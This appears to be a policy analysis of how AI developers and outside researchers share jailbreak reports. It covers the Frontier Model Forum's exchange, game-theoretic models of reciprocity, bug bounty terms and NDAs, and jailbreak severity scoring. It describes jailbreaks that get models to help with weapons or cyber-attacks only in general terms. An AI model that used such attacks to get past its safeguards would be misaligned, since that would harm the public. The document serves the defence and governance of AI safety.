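### Why concealed jailbreaks are hard to detect

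Naghizadeh and Liu assume that firms can observe something of one another's security, such as signs of an unreported breach. A hidden data breach may come to light when the stolen records turn up for sale. But a developer that finds a jailbreak in an internal test can fix it and tell nobody, and there is often no victim, thief or stolen record to reveal it.

Public test results are the most obvious substitute, but they measure how easily a model breaks, not what its developer knew. Gray Swan's tracker gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against chemical misuse. In its November 2026 reports, this was 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but neither figure is evidence that a developer withheld attacks.

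Such results could even point to the wrong developer. A company that finds many attacks, fixes them and tells nobody will do well on outside tests, while one that never looks for attacks will do badly despite having nothing to conceal. When FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, two withstood the attacks. The developers of those two probably know a lot about jailbreaks, so a monitor that treated weak results as a sign of concealment would clear the companies with the most to share.

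A developer's failure to share an attack is easier to detect when an outsider reported the attack. If a researcher sends the same jailbreak to three developers and none of them passes it on, the researcher can say so. Reciprocity should therefore work better for these attacks than for those a developer finds itself, unless a confidentiality agreement prevents the researcher from speaking.

A member can also appear to cooperate while contributing only minor attacks, and a common severity scale would help the others notice this. After Claude Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that unlock cyber-attack abilities. It runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into a working attack,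 and how easily attackers can obtain it. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the FMF has since released the first version of its own framework.

Anthropic designed its scale to measure risk, so an exchange that used it to credit members could give more credit for an old public jailbreak than for an equally powerful new one, which the other members need more. A public jailbreak gets the full score for how easily attackers can obtain it, while one that a trusted reporter has kept confidential gets zero for that part. The exchange could leave that part out, but it would still have to decide who does the rating, since a contributor that wants credit has a reason to exaggerate.

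### Leaks and the size of the exchange

In the basic formula, a larger exchange is always easier to sustain, because each new member adds G to the gain and nothing to the loss. This may not hold for jailbreaks, which overlap and can leak. The following extension uses invented numbers and is not from Naghizadeh and Liu.

Suppose a member's total gain is 2√(N − 1), so that each additional member adds less than the one before. Contributing costs 1 in effort and other fixed losses. Each recipient also has a 2% chance of leaking what it receives, and the contributor loses 20 if there is a leak. The cost of contributing is then

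L = 1 + 20 × (1 − 0.98^(N−1))

The threshold for d is this cost divided by the total gain. In the last column, gains grow in proportion to membership instead of overlapping, and are scaled so that the total with six members is the same.

| Members | Chance of a leak | Cost | Gain with overlap | Threshold with overlap | Threshold with proportional gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 1.40 | 2.00 | 0.70 | above 1 |
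| 4 | 6% | 2.18 | 3.46 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 10% | 2.92 | 4.47 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 17% | 4.33 | 6.00 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 32% | 7.38 | 8.72 | 0.85 | 0.43 |

When members' attacks overlap, the patience threshold rises from about 0.65 with six members to about 0.85 with twenty, so members of the larger exchange must be more patient. If gains instead grow in proportion to membership, the threshold falls, even though leaks become just as likely as they do when attacks overlap.

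The exchange size that benefits members most also differs from the size that is easiest to sustain. With overlap, a member's net gain per round is highest with ten members, but the threshold is lowest with four. An exchange that keeps admitting members as long as everyone gains could therefore grow until it is no longer stable.

Better security can remove most of the problem. If each recipient's chance of leaking were 0.5% instead of 2%, the threshold would be about 0.33 with six members and 0.32 with twenty. In this example, the organisers would improve stability more by securing the channel than by turning applicants away.

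### The Frontier Model Forum's exchange

The closest real case is the exchange among the FMF's six members. It began informally with material that members had already published. The FMF briefed members on lessons from these publications, which included several jailbreaks from Anthropic and reports by OpenAI on how people misuse its models, and helped to notify researchers at the other companies. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all its members then signed a voluntary agreement, which it announced in March 2025. The agreement covers three categories of information:

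- weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks
- threats, such as who is attacking the models and how
- model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm

The agreement focuses on serious risks to national security and public safety, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyber-attacks. It may therefore not cover an ordinary jailbreak for writing fraudulent emails.

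Members also accept limits on how they use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's brief of May 2026 lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, testing models, training them to close known safety gaps, and preparing for incidents. All nine serve safety or security, and none covers using a rival's jailbreak in a sales pitch. These limits should make contributing less risky, although a company that builds a safer model from shared attacks can still sell that model.

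The same brief describes information sharing in general as reciprocal and heavily dependent on trust. It calls the first year's results promising and credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies. The Frontier Model Forum reported in its earlier update that it had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test datasets for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. These are the Forum's claims about its own programme, and it hasn't published the evidence outsiders would need to check them.

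The Frontier Model Forum doesn't appear to have published how much its members share in total or how much each contributes. Its *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three documents about the exchange: the announcement, the update and the brief. None of them gives the number of jailbreaks shared, the share that came from each company, or the time between finding an attack and sharing it. No title in the Forum's *Publications* list suggests that such figures appear elsewhere. In August 2026, AI Frontiers asked for public disclosure of how much the exchange is used.

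Members can reciprocate while keeping their exchanges secret from outsiders, because they only need to know what the others contribute. Publishing the total number of attacks shared would prove little, since many could be variants of one attack. More useful figures would be the number of distinct methods, how many were unpublished when members shared them, and how many came from the largest contributor.

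The exchange clearly meets one condition of the theory, because the same few companies deal with one another repeatedly and the three documents mention no final date. Whether it meets the others is unknown. Outsiders can't measure how much the members value future rounds, and companies racing to release the next model may value them little. The documents also don't describe how anyone would check whether a member is holding attacks back, or what would happen to a member that did. The FMF's staff may do some of this informally, and they would be the natural monitor because they don't sell models, but they would see only what members choose to send.

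Reciprocity may also have little to do with the sharing. If members mostly contribute attacks that they have already fixed or published, they lose almost nothing by sharing them and might do so even if they exchanged attacks only once. The early briefings on published jailbreaks fit this explanation. The two explanations differ on what should happen when a large contributor stops sharing. Under reciprocity, the other members should soon share less as well, but members that contribute only fixed or published attacks have little reason to change.

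The FMF's planned pilot with non-members would enlarge the exchange. In the example with leaks, growth from six members to ten would raise the threshold from 0.65 to 0.72 if the newcomers' attacks overlapped with existing ones, and lower it to 0.54 if the gains were proportional. The companies with the weakest safeguards may bring few new attacks, because attacks that work on their models often fail on better-protected ones. Reciprocity therefore gives existing members little reason to admit these companies, yet the public might gain most from their admission, since attackers can move to the weakest model. The members would need another reason to admit them, such as fear that a disaster caused by any model would bring strict regulation for all members.

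### Sharing information about copied models

Some members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) also exchange information about distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The FMF's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as a cheap way to transfer abilities from a large model to a smaller one with little loss of performance. Many companies legitimately distill their own models.

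In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the FMF to detect competitors distilling their models without permission. OpenAI confirmed its participation, while Anthropic, Google and the FMF declined to comment. Citing an unnamed person, the article gives a US government estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in annual profit. That figure is hard to check, and the three companies had not shown how much of China's progress depended on distillation. Still, losses of this kind might give them a reason to cooperate. A cheap imitation of Claude can take customers from ChatGPT as well as from Claude, so OpenAI benefits when Anthropic prevents one.

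Let H be what a contributor gains when other developers use its information against a common competitor. If k others share, a developer gets kG + H − L by sharing and kG by withholding. If H is greater than L, sharing is the best choice even in a single round, and the exchange doesn't depend on patience, monitoring or punishment. If L is 3 and H is 2, sharing still needs repetition, but a member loses only 1 by contributing. With six members and G = 1, a member that shares gets 5 + 2 − 3 = 4 in every round, while one that withholds gets 5 once, so the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

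For any H below L, the threshold is (L − H)/[(N − 1)G].

Contributing is probably less risky here, too. A developer that reports a copying campaign reveals who is copying its model and how, which is less embarrassing than revealing a working jailbreak and of little use to criminals. In a memo to Congress, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, and Anthropic has publicly named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, so neither company seems to treat the copying of its models as a secret.

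The information may also overlap less. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI, warns that the copiers spread their requests across several providers to avoid detection at any single point. Suppose a campaign sends 1,000 suspicious requests to each of five developers, and investigators need 3,000 to recognise the pattern. Any three developers could then detect the campaign by pooling their records, but none could do so alone. Until three have contributed, each additional contributor makes the others' data more useful, and a developer that withholds its records may prevent the discovery of a campaign against itself.

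| Condition | Jailbreaks | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| The same companies meet repeatedly | Yes | Yes |
| Cost of contributing | Higher: reveals a weakness and may leak | Probably lower |
| Contributor's own benefit when others use the information | Small or indirect | Direct, through protected revenue |
| Value of additional contributors | Falls as attacks overlap | Can rise when campaigns are spread out |
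| Others can detect withholding | Rarely | Sometimes, if a campaign appears in several companies' records |

Even with these advantages, the exchange seems limited, which Hindustan Times attributes to uncertainty about antitrust law. Sharing also can't stop every method of copying. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that direct attempts may be simple enough to stop, but buying records of other people's conversations with a model is much harder to prevent. The buyer never has to send the developer a suspicious request, so pooled records may contain no sign of the copying.

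If antitrust guidance becomes clearer, information sharing about distillation should grow sooner than sharing about jailbreaks. This would be weak evidence that the companies had learned to trust one another with attacks on their own models, because their interest in protecting revenue would be enough to explain it.

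## Reputation and payment for researchers who report attacks

Developers can reward one another by exchanging attacks. Outside researchers have no model to protect and little use for other people's jailbreaks, so they need another reason to report what they find, usually money or public credit. OpenAI and Anthropic, the leading developers with formal jailbreak programmes, mostly offer only one of these.

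### The researcher's options

Suppose an independent researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets models from three companies to help with a chemical weapon. She has five options.

| Option | Money | Credit | Risk | Future access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report it privately | None | Some, if the developer lets her publish later | She admits to breaking the usage rules and may get no reply | May gain contacts at the developer |
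| Enter a bug bounty | A reward, if the developer accepts her and her finding | Little, if she has to sign a secrecy agreement | Low legal risk, but she may lose the right to publish | May get invitations to later tests |
| Publish it | None directly | The most, and immediately | Criminals may use it, and developers may close her accounts or sue | May lose developers' trust |
| Sell it to criminals | Whatever the buyer pays | None, except among criminals | Prosecution, and a share in any harm | Lost if anyone finds out |
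| Say nothing | None | None | Somebody else may report or misuse it first | Unchanged |

Telling all three companies privately would probably protect the most people, but the researcher wouldn't be paid and couldn't be sure of getting any credit. Publishing gives her the most credit but puts the public in the most danger.

A researcher's decision to report an attack depends partly on her career. Academics need publications, and professional testers need income. Many hobbyists seem to care little about money. The prizes in Gray Swan's spring 2025 competition came to only about $86 per participant, so most entrants can't have expected to earn much. A competition can publish a ranking without publishing the attacks, which gives hobbyists status at little risk to anyone.

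### Which companies accept jailbreak reports

Most AI companies have no clear procedure for a researcher who finds a jailbreak. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, drawn from the market research firm Gartner's lists of AI products in nine categories. They looked for policies in the standard security files that websites publish, on the main bug bounty platforms, and through search engines.

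Of the vendors, 96 (36%) had no apparent way to report a flaw of any kind. About 40% ran a bug bounty, and 16% had a formal policy for accepting reports but didn't pay for them. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws.

Three of the eleven policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them. Piao and colleagues report this as an acceptance rate of 27%, but those three policies are only about 1% of the whole sample. Vendors were much more willing to accept reports of attacks that threatened their own property or their customers' data. Nine of the ten policies that mentioned model extraction, which means copying a model through its responses, accepted reports of it. For prompt injection, the figure was 10 out of 14.

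The study divides the vendors into three groups:

- **Proactive (46 vendors):** they explain how to report AI flaws, though some exclude certain kinds or send them to an unpaid channel.
- **Silent (115 vendors):** they have a reporting channel but don't say whether it covers AI flaws.
- **Restrictive (103 vendors):** 96 have no channel, and seven refuse reports about AI.

A company can be proactive in this sense and still refuse jailbreak reports, as Google does. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may also still fix them. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, has such a policy but has fixed a serious prompt injection vulnerability.

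Google said it excluded jailbreaks from its bug bounty because they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent completely. OpenAI similarly argued that problems with a model's behaviour don't suit bug bounties because developers can't fix them directly. Conventional bounties protect a company's systems and customers, and jailbreaking a chatbot doesn't give someone access to another person's account. But this standard leaves out people who could be hurt by a weapon that a jailbroken model helped someone build, even if they never used the model.

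Piao and colleagues collected policies up to August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since become more willing to accept some jailbreak reports. AI Frontiers described the main developers' arrangements in August 2026.

| Developer | Route for jailbreaks | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bug bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks | Researchers need approval and must sign a secrecy agreement |
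| Anthropic | Bug bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks | Researchers need approval and must sign a secrecy agreement |
| Anthropic | Cyber-attack jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Open to anyone, with no secrecy agreement and no payment |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a form for legal complaints | No promise of a reply or a fix |
| Meta | None in its disclosure programme | Excludes jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI | A safety email address | Excludes jailbreaks from its bounty |

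"Weapons-related" here means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The AI Frontiers article describes trying Google's feedback options and finding no way to report a jailbreak method, only ways to complain about one particular answer. It also criticises bounties that open for only a month or two and cover one product or kind of attack, because a researcher who finds something in another month has nowhere to send it.

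The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades AI developers on risk assessment, but the category covers much more than disclosure, so a researcher can't use the grade to decide where to report an attack. In summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all got a C+, although only two of them run a bounty for jailbreaks. Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−.

Rewards for AI flaws in general are at least comparable to those for conventional flaws. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programmes whose rewards for AI flaws were public. Twenty used the same prices as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. The highest AI reward never exceeded the highest conventional one. Most of these programmes don't accept jailbreaks, so the figures are weak evidence of what a jailbreak would earn.

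### The dispute over secrecy agreements

OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement for its weapons bounty covers all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's forbids researchers from disclosing jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's express consent, even after it has fixed them. According to AI Frontiers, these restrictions have no end date.

Conventional cybersecurity, by contrast, usually relied on coordinated disclosure. A researcher told the company about a flaw first and kept it from the public during an embargo of a few months. She could warn other affected companies during the embargo and publish afterwards. AI Frontiers argues that NDAs are eroding this compromise, in conventional bug bounties as well as in AI.

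Critics object most to the loss of credit. Researchers who can't mention their best work can't use it to get a job, a grant or an invitation to test another model. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially without guaranteed payment. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for its GPT-5.5 model, many users of the technology forum Hacker News complained that participants would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their submissions. One wrote that the work suited their interests but that signing an NDA was "a lot to ask". Forum commenters are a poor sample of researchers, but their comments show that some people with relevant skills may stay away.

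Critics also say that NDAs prevent warnings to other developers. If the researcher in our example submits her jailbreak to OpenAI, it isn't clear whether she may still report it to the other two companies. OpenAI could warn some other developers itself through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members can share jailbreaks with one another, but she can't make OpenAI do so or check whether it has. SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 did worst in FAR.AI's tests, isn't a member of the Forum.

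NDAs are meant to keep dangerous methods from spreading. A researcher who publishes too early gives criminals a working attack, and AI Frontiers accepts that this is a serious risk. Secrecy can be useful even after a fix, because altered versions of a jailbreak often still work and other companies' models may remain vulnerable. A bounty may also have hundreds of participants, and an attack can become public if just one of them misjudges the danger.

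These are good reasons to keep the text and method of a weapons-related jailbreak secret for a long time. They are much weaker reasons to hide that the jailbreak existed, how serious it was and how long the developer took to fix it, and they don't justify withholding the jailbreak from another developer whose model it breaks. AI Frontiers proposes an NDA along these lines, which would cover full prompts and harmful answers but let the researcher describe her work in general terms after a fix or a set period. She could also notify governments and other affected developers. After the Fable 5 suspension, developers will probably resist the exception for governments more than the other exceptions.

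Anthropic already accepts most of these terms for cyber-attacks. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without an NDA, publish it after agreeing on the timing, and report it to other developers. AI Frontiers attributes the difference from the weapons programme to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the cyber channel shortly after the government suspended the model, when the company needed to show that it handled such reports well.

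The timing supports this explanation, but there are other reasons to treat the two areas differently. In its post announcing the channel, Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. That view concerns software flaws, which can be patched, whereas the public has no patch for nerve agent instructions revealed by a jailbreak. The difference in danger could justify more secrecy about weapons methods, but not an NDA that also restricts public credit for the researcher.

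### Paid secrecy and unpaid credit

A simple comparison shows which researchers would prefer which terms. Let R be the reward in a closed bounty, g the chance that the developer accepts her finding and pays, and C what public credit is worth to her. The closed bounty is worth gR on average, and an open, unpaid channel is worth C. She prefers the open channel if

C > gR

If the reward is $20,000 and she has a 25% chance of getting it, the closed bounty is worth $5,000 to her. A doctoral student might well value a published finding at more than that, while a professional tester whose clients never read research papers might not. (The amounts are invented.)

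Trust matters as much as the size of the reward. If the researcher suspects that the developer will play down her finding, she may lower her estimate of g to 10%. The bounty is then worth only $2,000 to her, and the developer would have to offer $50,000 to bring that value back to $5,000. A developer could attract more researchers by grading reports fairly, without raising the bounty. It could also offer money and delayed credit together, which would be worth gR + C to her. The credit would not increase the developer's payments, though it may embarrass the company.

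Researchers can't report a weapons-related jailbreak through a channel for cyber-attacks. But they can choose which kinds of jailbreak to look for, so each channel's terms influence which kinds get the most attention.

NDAs also reduce the reward for finding attacks that work on many models. Suppose each of the three affected companies would pay $10,000 for the jailbreak in the example. If the NDA lets the researcher submit it only once, she gets $10,000 for something worth at least $30,000 to the three companies together. She has little reason to spend a week testing whether an attack on one model also works on others, even though their developers would want to know.

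A paid report doesn't necessarily enter a shared pool of attack data. Under a bounty, a researcher who wanted to publish an attack sells it to a developer that has commercial reasons to withhold it. The developer can fix its own model, but users of other models benefit only if the developer shares the report.

### What higher rewards achieved at Google

The best evidence on payment comes from conventional software flaws. In July 2024, Google's main bug bounty raised its rewards, which had barely changed since 2013. The maximum for the most sensitive systems went from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least sensitive stayed the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares reports from January 2023 to June 2024 with those from the following six months. It covers 957 confirmed flaws from 487 researchers, excluding duplicates. It also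 examines two smaller Google bounties whose rewards hadn't changed.

The number of flaws rose by about 13 a month, or 37%. But monthly numbers vary a lot, and when Wang and colleagues tested for a jump in July 2024, they couldn't rule out chance. The evidence was stronger for flaws in the most sensitive systems, which increased by three a month, with a statistically significant jump in July. The two bounties with unchanged rewards showed no significant increase in any kind of flaw.

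To measure how strongly researchers responded, the study used the elasticity of supply:

elasticity = % change in flaws found / % change in average reward

An elasticity of 1 means that a 10% higher reward brings 10% more flaws.

| Kind of flaw | Found per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 9.88 → 15.33 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 |
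| Report of exceptional quality | 1.50 → 4.67 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 |

The two kinds can overlap, since an excellent report can describe a severe flaw. For reports of exceptional quality, the elasticity is 211% / 157% = 1.34. Wang and colleagues estimated a higher elasticity, 7.24, for flaws in the most sensitive systems. Both estimates are imprecise because the most valuable flaws are rare. The plausible range is 0.36 to 5.39 for exceptional reports and 2.20 to 32.44 for the most sensitive systems.

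Extra reports can be expensive even when elasticity is high. Google's monthly payments for exceptional reports rose from about $7,600 to $60,800, and it received 3.17 more of them a month, so each additional report cost about $16,800. This is more than the new average reward because Google also paid more for the reports it would have received anyway. The same calculation for severe flaws gives about $17,100 each. Both figures assume that the higher rewards caused the whole increase in reports.

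The higher rewards left the number of people reporting for the first time each month about the same, but a small group of these newcomers found far more flaws than earlier newcomers had. Researchers who already took part also found more of the most valuable flaws. Wang and colleagues suggest there are two types of participant. Professionals treat the work as a major source of income and go where the pay is good. Others come across a flaw while using a product. They need enough money to make writing the report worthwhile, but paying them more than that has little effect.

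The study can't show where the productive newcomers came from. None had moved from Google's other bounties, but some may have moved from other companies' programmes, in which case those companies lost part of what Google gained. Something else may also have changed around July 2024, although the team found no major change at competing programmes. The team worked at Google Research and used data that outsiders can't check.

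Bounties may work differently for jailbreaks than for software flaws. Google's bounty rewarded flaws that engineers could confirm and repair, whereas a jailbreak may work only some of the time and survive the first fix. Researchers can also easily produce many versions of one jailbreak. In 2025, people used AI tools to send conventional bounties so many worthless reports that reviewers at some programmes could barely cope. A developer that paid for every working prompt would invite the same problem. Paying for each new method, with much larger rewards for methods that work on many requests, would fit the results of Google's bounty better.

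### Selling a jailbreak

A researcher who distrusts the official channels might sell an attack to a criminal instead. An AI Frontiers article reports that Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher may prefer the black market if no legitimate channel pays well. The article gives no prices for such sales, so a developer can't use it to estimate the payment needed to outbid a criminal.

A skilled buyer wouldn't pay much more for a jailbreak than it would cost to find one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* put this cost at $24 for cyber-attacks with Grok 4.5, and some of the working jailbreaks used parts that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. A jailbreak for that model should be nearly worthless to a skilled criminal, though someone without those skills might still pay for convenience. For the strongest two models, FAR.AI's estimate of more than $14,000 is a minimum,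 so it doesn't limit what a buyer might offer.

These are search costs from one team's tests, and actual prices could be quite different. A buyer may pay extra for an unreported attack, or very little because he can't check that it works before paying. Still, the estimates suggest that competition from criminals would matter mainly for the best-defended models. Jailbreaks for poorly defended models are so easy to find that developers would achieve little by buying them one at a time.

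### Severity scores as a form of credit

A severity score could give a researcher credit without revealing her attack. She could tell an employer that she had reported a jailbreak of the second-highest severity in March and that the developer had fixed it in April, and a criminal would learn almost nothing useful. Her NDA would have to permit her to say this, and every company would have to use the same severity scale.

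The two existing candidates are Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale and the FMF's Jailbreak Rating Framework of November 2026. Both rate jailbreaks that help with cyber-attacks, and they divide severity into nearly the same four parts. Kumari reports that the FMF invited comments on version 1.0 of its framework until 21 December.

| Anthropic's draft | FMF's framework | What raises the score |
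|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope | It works for more targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | Turning it into a real attack takes less skill and effort |
| Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Other people can obtain the technique more easily |

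In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) compares the FMF's framework to CVSS, the standard scale for rating conventional software flaws. Anthropic adds up the scores for the framework's four parts and converts the total into one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Reviewers may not lower the level, but they may raise it, for example if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak.

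Anthropic works through an example using Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Suppose a jailbreak gets a present-day model to find Log4Shell:

1. Every security scanner already detects the flaw, so the capability gain is 0.
2. A capability gain of 0 ends the scoring.
3. The jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy to use or easy to find it is.

The same jailbreak would have scored higher if it had found Log4Shell in December 2021, when supposedly no other tool could. The score depends on the date, so a researcher who reports an impressive jailbreak in January could get a low score if the decision comes in June, after other tools have caught up. That score may be right for the danger in June, but it undervalues what she found. A bounty program could avoid this by scoring each report as of the day it arrived.

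### Lower scores for keeping a secret

Anthropic's draft gives public techniques the full score for discoverability. A technique scores 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential or if finding it takes months of specialist work. SecurityBrief UK describes a middle level for techniques that testers can find with ordinary effort.

As a measure of present danger, this makes sense, because criminals can't use a technique that they don't have. As a measure of credit, it has an odd effect. Suppose a scale has four parts, each scored from 0 to 3, and a jailbreak gets 3, 2 and 3 for the first three. (The scale and the scores are invented.)

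| What the researcher does | First three parts | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the technique confidential | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Posts it online | 8 | 3 | 11 |

A researcher who keeps an attack secret gets a lower severity score than she would for disclosing the same attack. She also gets a lower score for a technique that took months to find than for one that anyone could have found in an afternoon. If bounties were based on these scores, or if researchers compared them as a sign of skill, the scale would penalise researchers who are careful about disclosure and those who find original attacks.

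The developer has the opposite incentive. It gets a lower score if it persuades the researcher to stay silent, so an NDA can make its public record look better as well as making its users safer. A developer that treats researchers well also has more reporters it can trust, and its lower scores are then a reward for good behaviour. Outsiders who see only the final score can't tell whether the developer persuaded researchers to stay silent or treated them well.

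Another difficulty is that the score depends on who counts as "trusted." A well-known tester who promises to keep a jailbreak secret may count, while an unknown student who makes the same promise may not. The student's jailbreak would then score higher than an identical one from the tester. The higher score could help her reputation, but it might also make officials more alarmed about her report than about the tester's.

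Developers could solve most of this by publishing two scores. The first would measure the present danger, including discoverability, and determine how urgently to respond. The second would leave out discoverability and determine the reward and credit. In the example, the researcher would get 8 out of 9 on the second score whether or not she kept the secret. A bounty could then add a bonus for confidential reporting and for previously unreported methods.

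### Who should do the grading

The developer has the best access to the model, but it gains from a low severity score, because a serious jailbreak is embarrassing and may cost more in rewards. The researcher has the opposite incentive. Disputes over severity are also common in conventional bug bounties, according to earlier research that Piao and colleagues cite.

Anthropic's rule that reviewers can raise the final level but not lower it gives some protection, but it applies only after someone has scored the four parts, which requires judgement. Capability gain gives the grader the most power, since a 0 ends the process. To score it, the grader has to decide which other tools are comparable and whether they do the job equally well. Anthropic made a similar comparison when it disputed the seriousness of the jailbreak that led to the Fable 5 suspension. It may have been right, but a developer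 in that position shouldn't be the only judge.

A fixed formula leaves less room for such judgements. 0DIN, an outside bug bounty for AI models, uses one to assess hundreds of submissions a month, according to 0DIN's *jef framework expansion giving back to the ai safety community*. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* is

score = 10 × (0.25 BV + 0.15 BM + 0.3 RT + 0.3 FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak breaks, BM is the share of tested models, and RT is the share of subjects for which it works. FD is the average fidelity of the answers, or roughly how good they are. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with a fidelity of 80%:

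1.5 (vendors) + 1.05 (models) + 2 (subjects) + 2.4 (fidelity) = 6.95

The formula gives a researcher a reason to test other companies' models, which an NDA with a single developer doesn't. The reward is modest, though. If the jailbreak worked on only two models from one vendor, with the same subjects and fidelity, it would still score 5.2.

Researchers can also learn to exploit a formula, for example by choosing easy subjects to raise the share on which a jailbreak works. Somebody still has to judge the fidelity of each answer. The formula also doesn't measure whether the answers give an attacker anything new, so a jailbreak that reveals only what is already in textbooks could score well. A high score on 0DIN's formula therefore doesn't imply a high score on Anthropic's scale, or vice versa.

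An AI Frontiers article proposes that developers keep grading reports for now, but with a public rubric and a right of appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics. The article's preferred long-term arrangement is an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports for all developers. Its independence would depend partly on how it is funded. A grader that relies on one developer for its income has a reason to keep scores low, and one that takes a share of the rewards has a reason to raise them, so a fixed fee from several developers would be safer.

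Full appeals take time, and many researchers won't bother over a small reward. As a quicker check, developers could also have outside experts regrade a random sample of reports without seeing the original scores. If a developer had given 20 reports an average of 1.5 and the experts gave them 2.5, researchers would know to expect low scores from that developer, even if the reports stayed secret.

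## Rationing access to shared attacks and tests

The organisers of a pool can ration access in two ways. They can admit only companies that contribute, which turns the pool from a public good into a club good and gives each company a selfish reason to share. They can also limit how much any user sees, or how soon, which slows leaks and keeps tests useful. A pool can use either measure alone. For example, a website can be open to everyone but limit daily downloads, while a club can let its members see everything.

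### Exclusion in the sharing game

In the one-round sharing game among N developers, withholding is always better, because a withholder avoids the loss L and still receives G from every developer that shares. Now suppose that a developer that contributes nothing also receives nothing. If k others share, the payoffs are

sharing: kG − L

withholding: 0

If all the others share, contributing pays whenever

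(N − 1)G > L

The table again uses six developers, G = 1 and L = 3. The club column is a worked example, not a result from Naghizadeh and Liu, who rely on repeated rounds instead.

| Other developers that share | Sharing | Withholding in an open pool | Withholding in a club |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

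Exclusion turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Universal sharing is now stable even if the developers meet only once, but so is universal withholding, because a developer that shares alone still loses 3. The club therefore needs enough founders who trust one another to start together. Four founders would break even, and a fifth developer would then gain 1 by joining them.

Exclusion also makes legal protection more useful. Lowering L from 3 to 1 changed nobody's choice in the open pool. In the club, the same change means a developer needs to see only two other contributors instead of four.

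The strongest developer may still stay out if the other five's attacks are worth less than 3 to it.

A club can check what members submit but not what they withhold, so a selfish member will contribute exactly the required minimum. If the minimum is a tenth of what each member has, and gains and losses shrink in proportion, each member nets 0.2 instead of the 2 it would net if everyone shared everything. All members would benefit from a higher minimum, but none has a reason to share more than the current one requires.

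### VirusTotal's rule of 2016

VirusTotal, a website owned by Google, runs suspicious files through many companies' antivirus scanners and reports each scanner's verdict. The companies provide their scanners in exchange for the files. But a company could also pay for a subscription, look up the verdicts automatically and pass them on to its customers as its own, according to SecurityWeek's *VirusTotal Policy Change Rocks Anti-Malware Industry*. The antivirus company Trend Micro claimed in Infosecurity Magazine's *VirusTotal Changes T&Cs to Stop Abuses* that some smaller firms did this instead of maintaining their own detection files.

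VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) announced on 4 May that any company with a scanner would have to add it to the public service before receiving the other scanners' verdicts through the automated interface. New scanners would also need a certification or independent review that followed the practices of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body.

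Established antivirus companies welcomed the change. Newer companies relied more on machine learning and had told customers that traditional antivirus software was obsolete. They resented the suggestion that they lived off other people's work. SecurityWeek predicted that the rules would exclude most of these newer companies.

The prediction was at least partly wrong. VirusTotal (2016) announced a machine-learning scanner from CrowdStrike on 25 August and one from Invincea the next day. SecurityWeek's *Machine Learning CrowdStrike Joins VirusTotal* described CrowdStrike, which commentators had accused in May of free-riding, as the first of the newer vendors to meet both requirements. Two new contributors in under four months are encouraging, but other companies may have preferred to give up access to the verdicts.

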